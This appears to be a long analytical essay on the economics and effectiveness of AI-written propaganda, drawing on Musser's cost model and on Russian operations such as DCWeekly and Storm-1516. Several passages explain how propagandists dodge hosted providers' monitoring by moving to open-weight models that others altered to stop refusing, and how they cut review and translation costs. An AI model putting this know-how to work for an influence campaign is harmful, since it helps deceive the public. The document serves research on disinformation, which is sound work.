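A propagandist who uses a hosted model risks being caught and losing the account. Musser assumes that the operator spends between half an hour and two hours getting a new one, at an average cost of $6.84 in wages. If the provider catches fewer than one draft in 1,000, monitoring hardly affects the budget. To drive a propagandist back to human writers, the provider would have to catch about 4 per cent of drafts (interval 0.9 to 12 per cent) and close the account each time.

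Even that assumes human writers are the only alternative. A propagandist who can switch to an open-weight model will do so once monitoring on the hosted model costs them more than the open model's lower quality would. Musser finds that if both models produce usable posts more than half the time, and the open one is 90 per cent as reliable as the hosted one, ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign.

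The paper's sensitivity analysis gives a much larger figure, $740,000, for a hosted model at 75 per cent and an open one at 70 per cent, with an interval reaching $3.0 million. This looks like a mistake. Averaged over the ranges in the table, the paper's equation gives about $96,000 for that case, and even the most extreme values in those ranges give only about $930,000. The lower figure strengthens Musser's conclusion that monitoring has little effect on costs.

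Operators can also improve an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of what they want. If that costs $600, it pays for itself after 130,000 to 250,000 posts (the paper gives both figures, in different sections, for nearly the same case). Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million, one estimate of GPT-3's training cost, pays for itself only after about 410 million posts. Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write them, so no single office would recover the cost.

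The weakest part of the model is the penalty for detection, because it counts only the time needed to open a new account. The operators of the sham International Burke Institute must have lost far more than two hours' wages when OpenAI exposed it. If an operator puts the damage from such an exposure at $10,000, Musser's equation implies that a hosted model that beats the open-weight one by the same margin as before is worth using only if the chance of detection is below about one in 900,000 drafts. A careful operator would switch to an open-weight model rather than stop using AI.

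### A simpler version

Four numbers are enough to rebuild the core of the argument. Let h be the cost of a post that a person writes, g the cost of generating a machine draft, r the cost of reviewing it, and p the share of drafts that are usable. To get one usable post, an operator needs 1/p drafts on average and pays g + r for each of them, good or bad. The machine saves money when

(g + r) / p < h

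These are Musser's quantities under shorter names: h is w/L, g is IC and r is w/(αL).

In an invented example, a writer earns $6 an hour and writes 12 posts an hour, so the cost of writing a post by hand, h, is 50 cents. The writer can review 60 drafts an hour, so the cost of reviewing a draft, r, is 10 cents. If a draft costs 1 cent to generate and half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs (1 + 10)/0.5 = 22 cents, a saving of 56 per cent. Using the model would cost more than writing by hand if fewer than 22 per cent of its drafts were usable.

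| Arrangement | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| People write everything | 50 cents |
| The model drafts, a person reviews, half the drafts are usable | 22 cents |
| The same, but the model is free | 20 cents |
| The model costs 1 cent a draft, and 90 per cent of drafts are usable | 12 cents |
| Nobody reviews, and the bad half goes out with the good | 2 cents |

Making the model free saves 2 cents, while removing the reviewer saves 20. But without a reviewer, an operation can post text that exposes its accounts. Musser mentions a network of Twitter accounts that were posting ChatGPT's stock refusal message in April 2023, presumably because nobody had checked the output. Anyone who searches for the phrase can find accounts that post it.

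The comparison with h also assumes that the alternative is original writing. Copying is cheaper still, so h was already close to zero for text that only has to fill a website. The sham institute relied on copying even though its operators had access to ChatGPT.

### From one post to a whole campaign

Suppose writing takes 30 per cent of a campaign's budget, and the rest goes on accounts, managers, advertising and other ways of reaching people. If AI cuts the cost of writing by 70 per cent, the total falls by 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. If writing were free, the total would fall by 30 per cent, and better language models could save more only by reducing the other costs too. The true share varies a great deal. It was surely far below 30 per cent for the Soviet AIDS story, and probably above it for the Internet Research Agency.

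Government departments rarely return savings, so an operator is more likely to spend the money on extra posts. Suppose a $1 million campaign publishes 600,000 posts, each of which costs 50 cents to write and gets 50 views, for a total of 30 million views. If a language model cuts the writing cost to 15 cents a post, the campaign's gain depends on whether its other costs grow with the number of posts.

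If every extra post needs its share of accounts and promotion, the full cost per post falls from $1.67 to $1.32, and the same budget buys about 760,000 posts, 27 per cent more than before. Total views rise by the same percentage if each post still gets 50 views, but stay at 30 million if each gets about 40. If views per post drop to 35, perhaps because other advertisers and activists are also posting more, total views fall by 11 per cent.

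If the existing accounts post more often, the $300,000 writing budget buys 2 million posts, more than three times as many as before. But the accounts have the same followers, and if those followers look at as many posts a day as they used to, each post gets 15 views and the total is still 30 million.

### What has changed since 2023

Musser's prices are now out of date. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it had fallen about 13-fold a year. Getting 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller fall, of five- to tenfold a year. For any given level of performance,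 the decline also slows with time, to a little under fivefold a year after two years.

None of those tests involves writing comments on news stories, but the exact rate makes little difference here because g was already so small. In the worked example, a 13-fold fall cuts g by 92 per cent, from 1 cent to less than a tenth of a cent, but cuts the cost of a usable post by only 8 per cent, from 22 cents to just over 20.

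Better open-weight models matter more. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most advanced ones. Short political comments don't need the most advanced model, so open models are probably almost as good as hosted ones for this work. If so, monitoring adds almost nothing to a propagandist's costs in Musser's equation.

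Yet state propagandists have kept using ChatGPT even as OpenAI has continued to catch them. Musser had allowed that propagandists may settle for whatever is easiest to use, even when it costs more in the long run, and that a department that gains status from its headcount has little reason to replace its writers.

AI agents could cut the larger costs. An agent is software in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Agents could lower r by checking one another's drafts. They could also choose which conversations to join, keep a fake person's history consistent and answer replies. In Musser's model, removing people entirely means a custom-trained model pays for itself after 10.7 million posts instead of 410 million. This assumes that nobody is needed even to pick the posts to reply to or to write the prompts, and agents can now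 do both.

Agents will be less able to cut the cost of distribution. They can run an account, but the platform can still close it, and they cannot supply it with real followers. Agents will also add to the competition for readers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon be running if they use cheap models. Agents will probably help propagandists most with work that used to need a skilled person for each target, such as long private conversations, where labour is most of the cost and the audience is one person anyway.

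### A real propaganda budget

Propaganda agencies do not publish their financial accounts, but in 2024 someone leaked internal files from the Social Design Agency. This Russian company is behind Doppelganger, a campaign best known for cloning the websites of European newspapers. According to CREST's *The Deceptors*, journalists and researchers received more than 2,700 of the agency's documents. In September 2024, the US Justice Department also published an affidavit supporting the seizure of web domains the campaign had used. According to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, the United States called the agency a "key actor" in a campaign that President Putin's administration directed.

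The agency worked to quotas. One project aimed at Germany and France called for 60 cartoons and 180 memes, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. The records list "ideologists", eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". In an internal report, the agency claimed that in the first four months of 2024 its bots generated 33.9 million comments and that it produced 39,899 "content units", including 4,641 videos and 2,516 memes and graphics.

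The comment figure is equivalent to about 280,000 a day, or 35,000 for each of the eight commentators if they had written them all. At Musser's average of 44 cents, writing the full total by hand would have cost about $15 million. Either the number is inflated or, more likely, software posted the same or similar text over and over. The German research centre CeMAS (2024) describes such a system on X, where one group of accounts published new posts and another amplified them. Using a language model to write this repeated text would save almost nothing. It might improve the comments at roughly the same price by making them more varied and harder to detect, as Goldstein and colleagues predicted.

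Advertising is the only item with a usable spending figure. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) combines leaked screenshots of the agency's Facebook advertising accounts with more than 8,000 advertisements researchers had already found. It estimates that the agency paid Meta at least $338,000 for advertisements in the European Union after the EU sanctioned it in July 2023, and got just over 123,000 clicks. Each click cost about $2.75, the price of six handwritten posts in Musser's model. On average, each advertisement cost about $42 to run and brought in about 15 clicks. Even if writing an advertisement cost ten times as much as writing a post, writing all 8,000 by hand would have cost about $35,000, a tenth of what the agency paid Meta. These are rough calculations from minimum estimates, and the agency's total budget is unknown. But for this part of the campaign, at least, free writing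 would have changed the cost very little.

The agency also claimed successes in the files. According to FinChannel, it took credit for a meme mocking President Zelensky that Elon Musk shared on X and other users reshared 86,000 times. If the claim is true, one popular account did more to spread the meme than the agency's bots could have. Jukes, in *'Engineering Human Souls'*, reports that an internal document defined success in Germany as the far-right party AfD polling at 20 per cent. The AfD won 20.8 per cent of the vote in the federal election of February 2025, so a manager could have reported that the agency had met its target. But German voters had plenty of other reasons to support the AfD, and a poll cannot separate those from the effect of the memes.

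### Whether demand is the limit

The cost model assumes that a propagandist can buy readers. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue instead that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and that supply hardly matters. More supply would increase consumption only if there were too little misinformation already, or if people were looking for falsehoods and failing to find them. Neither seems to be true. The internet is full of free misinformation that nobody reads, and the average user consumes very little of it. A small, very active minority consumes most of it. These people are distinguished by low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, which they had before they found any particular article.

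The three researchers give similar answers to two other worries. Better fakes would mostly go unseen, they argue, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, and propagandists still get by with old photographs and false captions decades after Photoshop appeared. AI can also write messages tailored to each reader, but it doesn't reduce the cost of delivering them, which the researchers call the bottleneck.

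Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) applies the argument to the elections of 2024, when the predicted flood of effective AI fakes did not arrive. It adds evidence that persuasion is hard even for people who can pay for an audience. In one American experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change people's minds, but point out that researchers paid people to take part in the experiments. A propagandist would first have to get people to start a conversation.

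The Soviet AIDS story fits this well, because it spread widely only once people feared the disease. But it also shows that demand can change quickly and an operation with a story ready can then benefit.

Critics have disputed the idea that demand comes first, though the debate is about misinformation in general, not AI. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, argue that polarisation and mistrust lead people both to accept false claims and to behave in the ways that others blame on those claims. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that misinformation can also worsen the social problems that make people receptive to it. If so, the supply of misinformation creates some of the later demand for it, and a study that takes demand as given will miss part of the effect. This objection is reasonable in principle, but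 it matters for the cost model only if the feedback is large and comes from messages that people actually see.

The exceptions that the sceptics themselves allow are more persuasive. Their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with strong news media, and they cannot rule out larger effects elsewhere. Where a language has few speakers and few news outlets, a propagandist may never have had anyone who could write in it, and AI removes that obstacle. Simon and Altay also concede that AI content could have more influence in a data void, a topic on which a search finds few reliable pages, though they doubt that it would outcompete other material even there. But when there is hardly any other material, a page doesn't have to be better than its rivals to be read, because people searching for the topic already want information about it.

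## DCWeekly: a Russian propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

The cost model implies that a language model saves little money for an operation that already copies its text. We can check this against a real case, DCWeekly, a website that posed as a right-leaning news outlet in Washington. Its operators filled it with copied news for more than two years, then began rewriting the news with AI in September 2023. Researchers at Clemson University downloaded nearly every article before they and the BBC exposed the site that December.

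*Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) describes how the operators made the site look genuine. They used a professional template and a logo showing the Capitol, and falsely claimed on the "About Us" page that DCWeekly had started as a printed weekly more than 20 years earlier. The site's 17 journalists were also fake. The photograph of "Jessica Devlin", listed as a senior political correspondent, showed the author Judy Batalion, and the operators also used it for a second reporter.

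The site also needed a steady supply of news, and it had published more than 40,000 stories by mid-November 2023. From late 2021 most came from RT and The Gateway Pundit, an American right-wing site, at about 400 a week. The operators replaced the original outlet's name with DCWeekly's, apparently automatically, so stories described Jim Hoft, who founded The Gateway Pundit, as "the founder of DCWeekly".

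DCWeekly had shared a server address with the personal websites of John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016. NewsGuard's *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* recounts that Dougan denied any connection to the site when the reporter asked him about it.

### How the operators laundered a story

DCWeekly published a small number of invented stories among the copied news. Linvill and Warren describe how these stories spread as narrative laundering, which they divide into placement, layering and integration, terms borrowed from money laundering. Their main example is a story that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York.

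Placement is the first appearance of the false claim. On 30 September 2023, a YouTube account posted its only video, in which a woman said she had served Zelenska while interning at Cartier and had lost her job over it. She briefly showed a receipt. An Italian news site later identified her as a student and salon manager living in St Petersburg.

Layering moves the claim to sources that look more credible. On 2 October a news site in Burkina Faso ran the story, and at least four other African sites followed within hours, all citing the video as their only evidence. The Nation, a Nigerian outlet, labelled its version "sponsored content", but readers who arrived from social media would not have seen the label. The next day an X account called Woke Martin, whose 306 followers were all empty accounts, posted about the story nearly a dozen times in replies to right-leaning influencers. One of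 these influencers shared it a day later and got almost 750,000 views. More than three dozen Russian outlets also ran the story, citing The Nation.

Integration is the stage when real people and trusted outlets spread the claim. Genuine Western news organisations were unlikely to help, and *Newsweek* was already fact-checking the story by 5 October. But the operators had their own American outlet, DCWeekly, which published the story on 3 October. English-speaking X users shared it well over 20,000 times.

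All this took less than a week, whereas the Soviet AIDS story took years to spread around the world after it first appeared in 1983. But the operators still had to find someone to appear on camera, get the story into foreign outlets and attract influencers who would repeat it.

The story about Zelensky's yachts took a similar route in November 2023. A man in a YouTube video alleged that the president had used associates to buy two yachts worth $75 million. The Associated Press found that both were still for sale, according to the source list in Swann's *Did Volodymyr Zelenskyy use US aid to buy yachts?* Mind.ua's *Russian propaganda spread the fake that Zelenskyy had bought two yachts*, which relays a BBC investigation, reports that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene cited the story in a post against aid to Ukraine. J.D. Vance, then a senator, complained that cuts to American benefits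 would pay for bigger yachts for Zelensky's ministers. Because American politicians repeated the story, it falls in Category Five of the Breakout Scale.

Linvill told the student newspaper Old Gold & Black (*Disinformation in the digital space*) that nobody had been talking about Zelensky's yachts before the Russian story, so the operation probably gave these politicians a talking point. It is much less likely to have changed their positions, since both had opposed aid to Ukraine since 2022. Congress passed a large aid package in April 2024. VOA (2024) reported that month that two Republican committee chairmen believed Russian propaganda had influenced some of their colleagues, but the chairmen were talking about Russian messages in general.

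### The switch to AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied the 22,889 articles that DCWeekly published between April and November 2023. They could trace every article published before 20 September to another site, which had published the same text almost word for word. Searches for phrases from articles published from that date on found no matches, but many of those articles contained the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story that another outlet, often Fox News, had published the same day.

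Leftover text from the model confirmed the date. One article published on 20 September ended with a note that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". Linvill and Warren estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of the stories included part of the operators' instructions. These fragments showed that the operators wanted the model to favour Republicans and Donald Trump, treat Democrats, "big corporations" and "big pharma" as villains, and be cynical about NATO and the American government. The model sometimes added a note that it had not followed these preferences.

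Some of the first day's rewrites went badly. A weather report became "FOX Weather's Exploitative Coverage of Hurricane Lee", and an article about a 9/11 ceremony was headlined "Hollow Words and Cynical Remembrance". Linvill and Warren suggest that such failures may have led the operators to use AI to choose the source articles too. Three published stories ended with an explanation of the score given to the article, such as 75 for one about alleged abuses at the American tax agency. The researchers don't know what score an article needed, or whether a person made the final choice.

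### More articles, on more subjects

After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. Its output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues rightly used the busier period before the slump as their baseline. Using the slump would have made the increase look larger. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for a jump at the cut-off date, and found a significant one. That result is less persuasive because output was unusually low in the weeks just before that date.

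The researchers acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time. This is a serious problem because they studied only one site and had no similar site that kept copying to compare it with. The operators may have returned from a break with more staff or with orders to publish more.

There is also reason to doubt that AI raised output by making articles cheaper to produce. The operators had previously copied articles, which cost almost nothing, and they could presumably have copied 1,000 a week. But they couldn't copy Fox News articles without readers recognising the text, and copying didn't let them add their own slant. AI solved both problems and also translated articles from Russian state media. Output may have risen because the operators now had more articles they could use.

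Wack and colleagues also report that the site's content became more diverse. They used a statistical method that sorts the words in a collection of articles into topics, in this case 28, and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread across the topics:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share of the article about the first topic, p₂ the share about the second, and so on. An article entirely about Ukraine has an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, an article that is 90 per cent about Ukraine and 10 per cent about the American budget has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. The maximum for 28 topics is 3.33.

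Average entropy rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. This is a 55 per cent increase, although the paper describes it as almost double. For an article with two topics, it is roughly equivalent to moving from a 92–8 split to an 83–17 split. The researchers repeated the calculation with between 4 and 48 topics, and entropy was lower before the switch every time.

However, this measures how mixed each article was, not how many topics the site covered. A site that publishes ten articles, each entirely about a different topic, has an average entropy of 0. A site that publishes ten articles, each split equally between Ukraine and the budget, has an average of 0.69, though it covers only two topics. The increase at DCWeekly therefore doesn't show that the site as a whole became broader.

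In a separate, more informative test, Wack and colleagues had another language model score, from 0 to 1, how well descriptions such as "The text mentions guns" fitted articles from June and October 2023. Between those months, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news. It fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for American domestic news.

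Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, just over two weeks after the switch, and the war in Gaza could account for some of these changes. The researchers therefore adjusted the guns and crime scores for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, and still found sizeable increases. But the operators had also begun taking stories from Fox News, so some of the change may come from what Fox covers. Wack and colleagues accept that the new mix of topics may not have been deliberate.

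### What readers thought of the articles

To find out whether the rewritten articles were less convincing, the researchers surveyed 892 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample was balanced by age, gender and political affiliation. The researchers excluded eight participants who finished in under 90 seconds and four who failed an attention check, leaving 880.

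The researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and showed each participant articles from one period. Participants rated how much they agreed with the researchers' summary of the article's main claim and how credible they found the website, both on five-point scales.

Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement above the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by only 0.012 on a scale rescaled to 0–1, or about a twentieth of a point on the original scale. Given the reported p-value of 0.513, a true difference of more than about a fifth of a point on the original scale is unlikely.

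The survey is good evidence that rewriting did not make these articles noticeably worse. It is weaker evidence about the site as a whole, because it used only ten articles from each period. If the ten rewritten articles were unusually good or bad, surveying more people would not correct for that. Both sets of articles also began as the work of professional writers at outlets such as RT and Fox News, so the survey tested the model's editing more than its original writing. The participants were paid to read the articles, so their answers don't show how many people would have come across them on their own.

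### The background articles and the invented stories

In the ten weeks after the switch, DCWeekly published more than 7,000 rewritten articles and nine of the invented stories that Linvill and Warren identified. The number of visitors to the site is unknown, but the researchers counted English-language social media posts about the invented stories in the month after each first appeared. The counts are deliberately conservative. The first eight stories were:

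| Date on DCWeekly (2023) | Invented claim | Posts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | Prince Andrew abused children while visiting Ukraine | 40,000 |
| 20 September | NATO servicemen assaulted a woman in Germany | 250 |
| 3 October | Zelenska spent $1.1 million at Cartier | 20,000 |
| 25 October | Ukraine planned to attack the German embassy in Kyiv | 160 |
| 30 October | Ukraine supplied weapons to Hamas | 6,000 |
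| 4 November | The killer of two Swedish football fans had fought for Ukraine | 35 |
| 4 November | Zelenska's foundation trafficked children | 4,000 |
| 24 November | Zelensky secretly bought two yachts | 40,000 |

All eight stories had the same website behind them, yet the most popular spread more than a thousand times as widely as the least popular. The background articles cannot explain that difference. The Prince Andrew story came out three weeks before the site switched to AI and did as well as the yacht story, so AI was evidently not needed to write the background articles. Those articles may still have helped, since the site already had an archive of copied ones by then.

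People who spread the stories often credited other outlets. A post about Cartier that got more than a million views named The Nation, and a prominent post about the yachts named The Islander, a site that had published the story three days before DCWeekly. DCWeekly had no social media accounts. Linvill and Warren say its contribution to each story is "impossible to measure with confidence".

It is reasonable to think that the background articles helped, because a story on an otherwise empty website would look suspicious to anyone who clicked on it. Researchers could test this by showing people the same story on a full site and on a bare one. But even if the articles did help, a few hundred might have worked as well as 7,000. The operators also made no apparent effort to get the rewritten articles noticed, so these were not extra chances to reach a large audience.

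### Storm-1516 and CopyCop

The operation continued after DCWeekly was exposed. In March 2024 *The New York Times* reported on similar sites that posed as newspapers in other American cities. According to the security company Recorded Future (2024), Dougan said he owned the new domains but denied that they belonged to a Russian influence operation. Recorded Future calls the network CopyCop, and it is also known as Storm-1516.

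Later evidence contradicts Dougan. *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (Dissent, 2024) quotes a *Washington Post* report on Russian documents showing that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had funded him. In November 2026 hackers published files from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”* (Hock, 2026) reports that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, financed his work. In 2022 and 2023, an associate whom earlier reports had identified as a GRU officer regularly sent him proof of payment for the running costs of his fake sites, so this support began before the switch to AI.

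The network has grown quickly, registering 120 new sites in three days in May 2024. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts at least 300 more between January and September 2025, including 94 aimed at Germany and more than 140 at France. Some published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before. AI probably helped most with these languages, because the network could fill an English site with copied news but would have needed translators for a Swahili one. The operators also lose little when a site is exposed and closes, because they can replace it cheaply.

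Nobody seems to have checked the results very carefully. Several of the new sites, including the Turkish one, still used "The World Times", the sample newspaper title from the website template.

DCWeekly had used a hosted OpenAI model, but by 2025 the network's operators were very likely running versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on their own servers, which the GRU reportedly helped pay for. Other developers had altered these versions to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Musser's cost model predicts this switch when a hosted provider becomes troublesome. Dougan complained at a Moscow event in January 2025 that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news.

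Recorded Future suggests that the alterations made the models worse at following instructions. In February 2025, one site published a passage in which the model discussed the request to rewrite the text and gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Recorded Future's explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's model had left similar notes on DCWeekly. In both cases, a person reading each article before publication would have caught the mistake. Skipping this review saved the operators money, since review is the largest cost of AI-written text in Musser's model, but it also gave investigators evidence.

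The available evidence suggests that the new sites attracted little attention by themselves. Recorded Future found in June 2024 that the network's new AI-generated content had received "little to no amplification on social media", and judged that people had probably written the stories aimed at particular targets. Of 35 American sites registered in January 2025, only six had carried an invented story or been mentioned on social media by that September. The other 29 were republishing news and may have been kept for later use.

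The invented stories could still reach millions. Books Bikes Boomsticks' *Don't get played* (2024), a blog post quoting BBC Verify, reports that one of them got at least 12 million views on X, more than half from a single post by the pro-Russian activist Jackson Hinkle. View counts don't show how many different people saw the story, and many of the views may have come from Hinkle's existing supporters. But one cooperative influencer was clearly more useful to the operation than dozens of websites.

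Old stories can also resurface. DW reports that NewsGuard found about 27,600 posts and articles mentioning Zelensky with words such as "yacht", "villa" or "mansion" in one week of February 2025, more than 26 times the previous level. President Trump called Zelensky a dictator that same week, which probably explains much of the interest. The count would also include posts that debunked the claims.

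The operation's funders may have seen more success than outsiders can confirm. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, by gnidaproject, describes leaked messages in which an official in Putin's administration shared a report on "successes in Armenia". The report concerned a May 2025 story on one of the network's French sites, which claimed that the Armenian prime minister had a mansion in Marseille.

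The files from Dougan's devices include a reconstruction of the program he wrote to mass-produce articles with AI. *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (Bernhard, 2026) calls this program the heart of the campaign. That may be true of Dougan's own work, but the audience figures don't support it for the operation as a whole. His employers also do not seem to have valued the program highly. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that he earned virtually nothing and by March 2026 was complaining that Russia's own internet restrictions would soon cut him off.

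Storm-1516 remained active despite the EU's sanctions against Dougan in December 2025. It ran one of the four foreign operations against France's municipal elections in March 2026, according to an interview published by IRIS (2026), and tried to inflame opinion before two German state elections. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes four false stories that X accounts connected to the operation started or helped to spread that summer. The operators copied the logos and websites of reputable news organisations for these stories. Such fakes don't need an archive of AI-written articles, because they use the reputation of a real news organisation.

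## Experiments on AI-written propaganda and repeated messages

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could write propaganda itself, whereas the later DCWeekly survey tested how well a model could rewrite articles by professional journalists. The researchers took six short articles that investigators had linked to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects to show the style. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each subject, 18 in all. The researchers discarded drafts only for being too long or too short.

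They also summarized each original's main claim in a sentence, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults rated four of the claims without reading anything about them, and the other two after reading an article on each.

| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
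| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that failed to make the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, after a fluent English speaker improved the instructions and examples | 46.4% |
| The same, counting only the best of the three articles on each subject | 52.7% |

Without any human help, GPT-3 was slightly less persuasive than the real propagandists. Discarding the two articles, out of 18, that didn't make the intended point made the gap too small to be statistically significant, and so did improving the instructions. The other 16 articles, or 89 per cent, were usable. In Musser's model, AI starts to save money when about 25 per cent of its output is usable, though Musser was estimating costs for short posts.

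The last row of the table gives the "best" articles an unfair advantage over the originals, because only the "best" articles were chosen for producing the most agreement in the survey itself. Some of them probably came top by luck. A propagandist would also need to run a similar survey to know which articles to pick.

The originals were also fairly easy to match, as only 38.7 per cent of their readers found them trustworthy. Few Americans had firm views on subjects such as medical supplies in Syria, and Goldstein told Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* that AI propaganda might have less effect on something like the choice between two presidential candidates.

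### Newer models

Single written messages do not seem to have become much more persuasive since GPT-3, although language models have improved enormously. Williams and colleagues describe a test of 24 models in which the larger ones were only slightly more persuasive, mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Figures in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) imply that a 200-word message shifted readers' views by about 7 percentage points, whether GPT-4o or the later GPT-4.5 wrote it. These two results come from separate studies, so the comparison is rough. Conversations with the same models were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than the messages, and most of the recent progress in AI persuasion has been in conversation.

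AI usually does about as well as human writers and sometimes better. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI messages had small effects, similar to those of messages by ordinary people. AI can also match experts at writing such text, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For *Beliefs and Sharing Intentions of Human- and AI-Generated Fake News* (February 2026), Ádám Stefkovics and Dömötör Gere showed people in 27 European countries real and fake headlines about the war in Ukraine, half of them by GPT-4. People believed the fake headlines less than the real ones, and whether a person or GPT-4 had written them made very little difference. In a Norwegian test, Americans rated AI-written disinformation as more credible and informative than human-written disinformation, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial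 intelligence makes fake news more credible*.

Williams and colleagues tested whether AI text can pass as human by asking 2,340 people in Britain to label news articles, account biographies, posts and replies as written by a person or by AI. The content came from people and from 13 models released between 2019 and 2024, and concerned either a member of parliament accused of misusing campaign money or a false date for local elections. Participants judged text from nine of the models to be human more than half the time. Text from Llama 3, the open-weight model that the CopyCop network later used, passed most often, at 62 per cent. On average, the models' text passed least often when it concerned the false election date, which required local knowledge of London. In a separate test with 2,200 prompts, only three of the models refused more than a tenth of the requests in any part of the test.

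However, passing as human may not make a message more persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved participants' views of several policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Telling participants that AI had written the message did not significantly change this effect. Human-sounding text probably matters more for keeping fake accounts undetected.

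### Identical copies and AI paraphrases

A high-volume campaign repeats the same message across many posts, so an experiment with one article can't measure the effect of repetition. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested repetition directly in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. Readers may recognise identical posts as the work of a single source, but AI paraphrases could seem to come from many people. That should make them more persuasive if the results of Harkins and Petty's experiments apply here.

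The researchers collected real copied tweets from two American campaigns of 2020. One campaign alleged that the presidential election had been stolen, and the other that a powerful elite was exploiting the COVID-19 pandemic. ChatGPT's paraphrases of these tweets had a 44 per cent more varied vocabulary and nearly the same meaning. In mid-2024, 1,200 Americans looked at posts about both subjects. One group saw identical copies, another saw paraphrases, and a control group saw other posts. In the first two groups, seven of every ten posts repeated the message. Participants then rated how true the claims were, how widely other people accepted them, and how likely they were to share one of the posts.

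| Outcome | Paraphrases compared with control | Copies compared with control | Paraphrases compared with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim | +0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | +0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) | +0.11 (−0.02 to 0.24) |
| Perceived consensus | +1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | +1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) | +0.53 (−0.96 to 2.02) |
| Willingness to share | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) | +0.08 (−0.01 to 0.18) |

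The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. (For belief and sharing, the copies and the paraphrases had separate control groups, so the first two columns do not subtract exactly to give the third.)

Neither copies nor paraphrases significantly raised belief in the exact claim or in two broader claims. Paraphrases made people think more of the public agreed, and copies made people less willing to share.

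It is unclear whether paraphrases raise perceived consensus more than copies do. The estimated increase is 1.73 points for paraphrases and 1.20 for copies, each with a margin of error of about 1.5, so only the estimate for paraphrases is significantly different from zero. But a direct comparison of the two groups gives a difference of 0.53 points, again with a margin of about 1.5, so copies could be better by almost a point or paraphrases by two. The same problem affects the results on sharing, although there the direct comparison comes closer to significance. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that they found little evidence of a difference on most outcomes, but their data don't show that the two methods are equally good either.

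The researchers also found that paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the evidence for this is weak. They had not planned the analysis, and the result only just reached significance (p = 0.046). They also checked whether party or familiarity with the claims changed each of their results, and reported only the significant cases. With that many checks, one or two would probably reach significance by chance.

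The lack of any effect on belief is surprising because psychologists have often found the illusory truth effect. The experiment may have been a poor test of it. Participants mostly disbelieved the claims, and many had probably heard them years earlier. The effect also tends to appear when people judge repeated statements alongside new ones, but here they judged only repeated ones. The proportion of seven posts in ten was also heavy-handed. Both groups rated the posts above 5 out of 6 for trying to persuade them, so rewording did not hide the intent.

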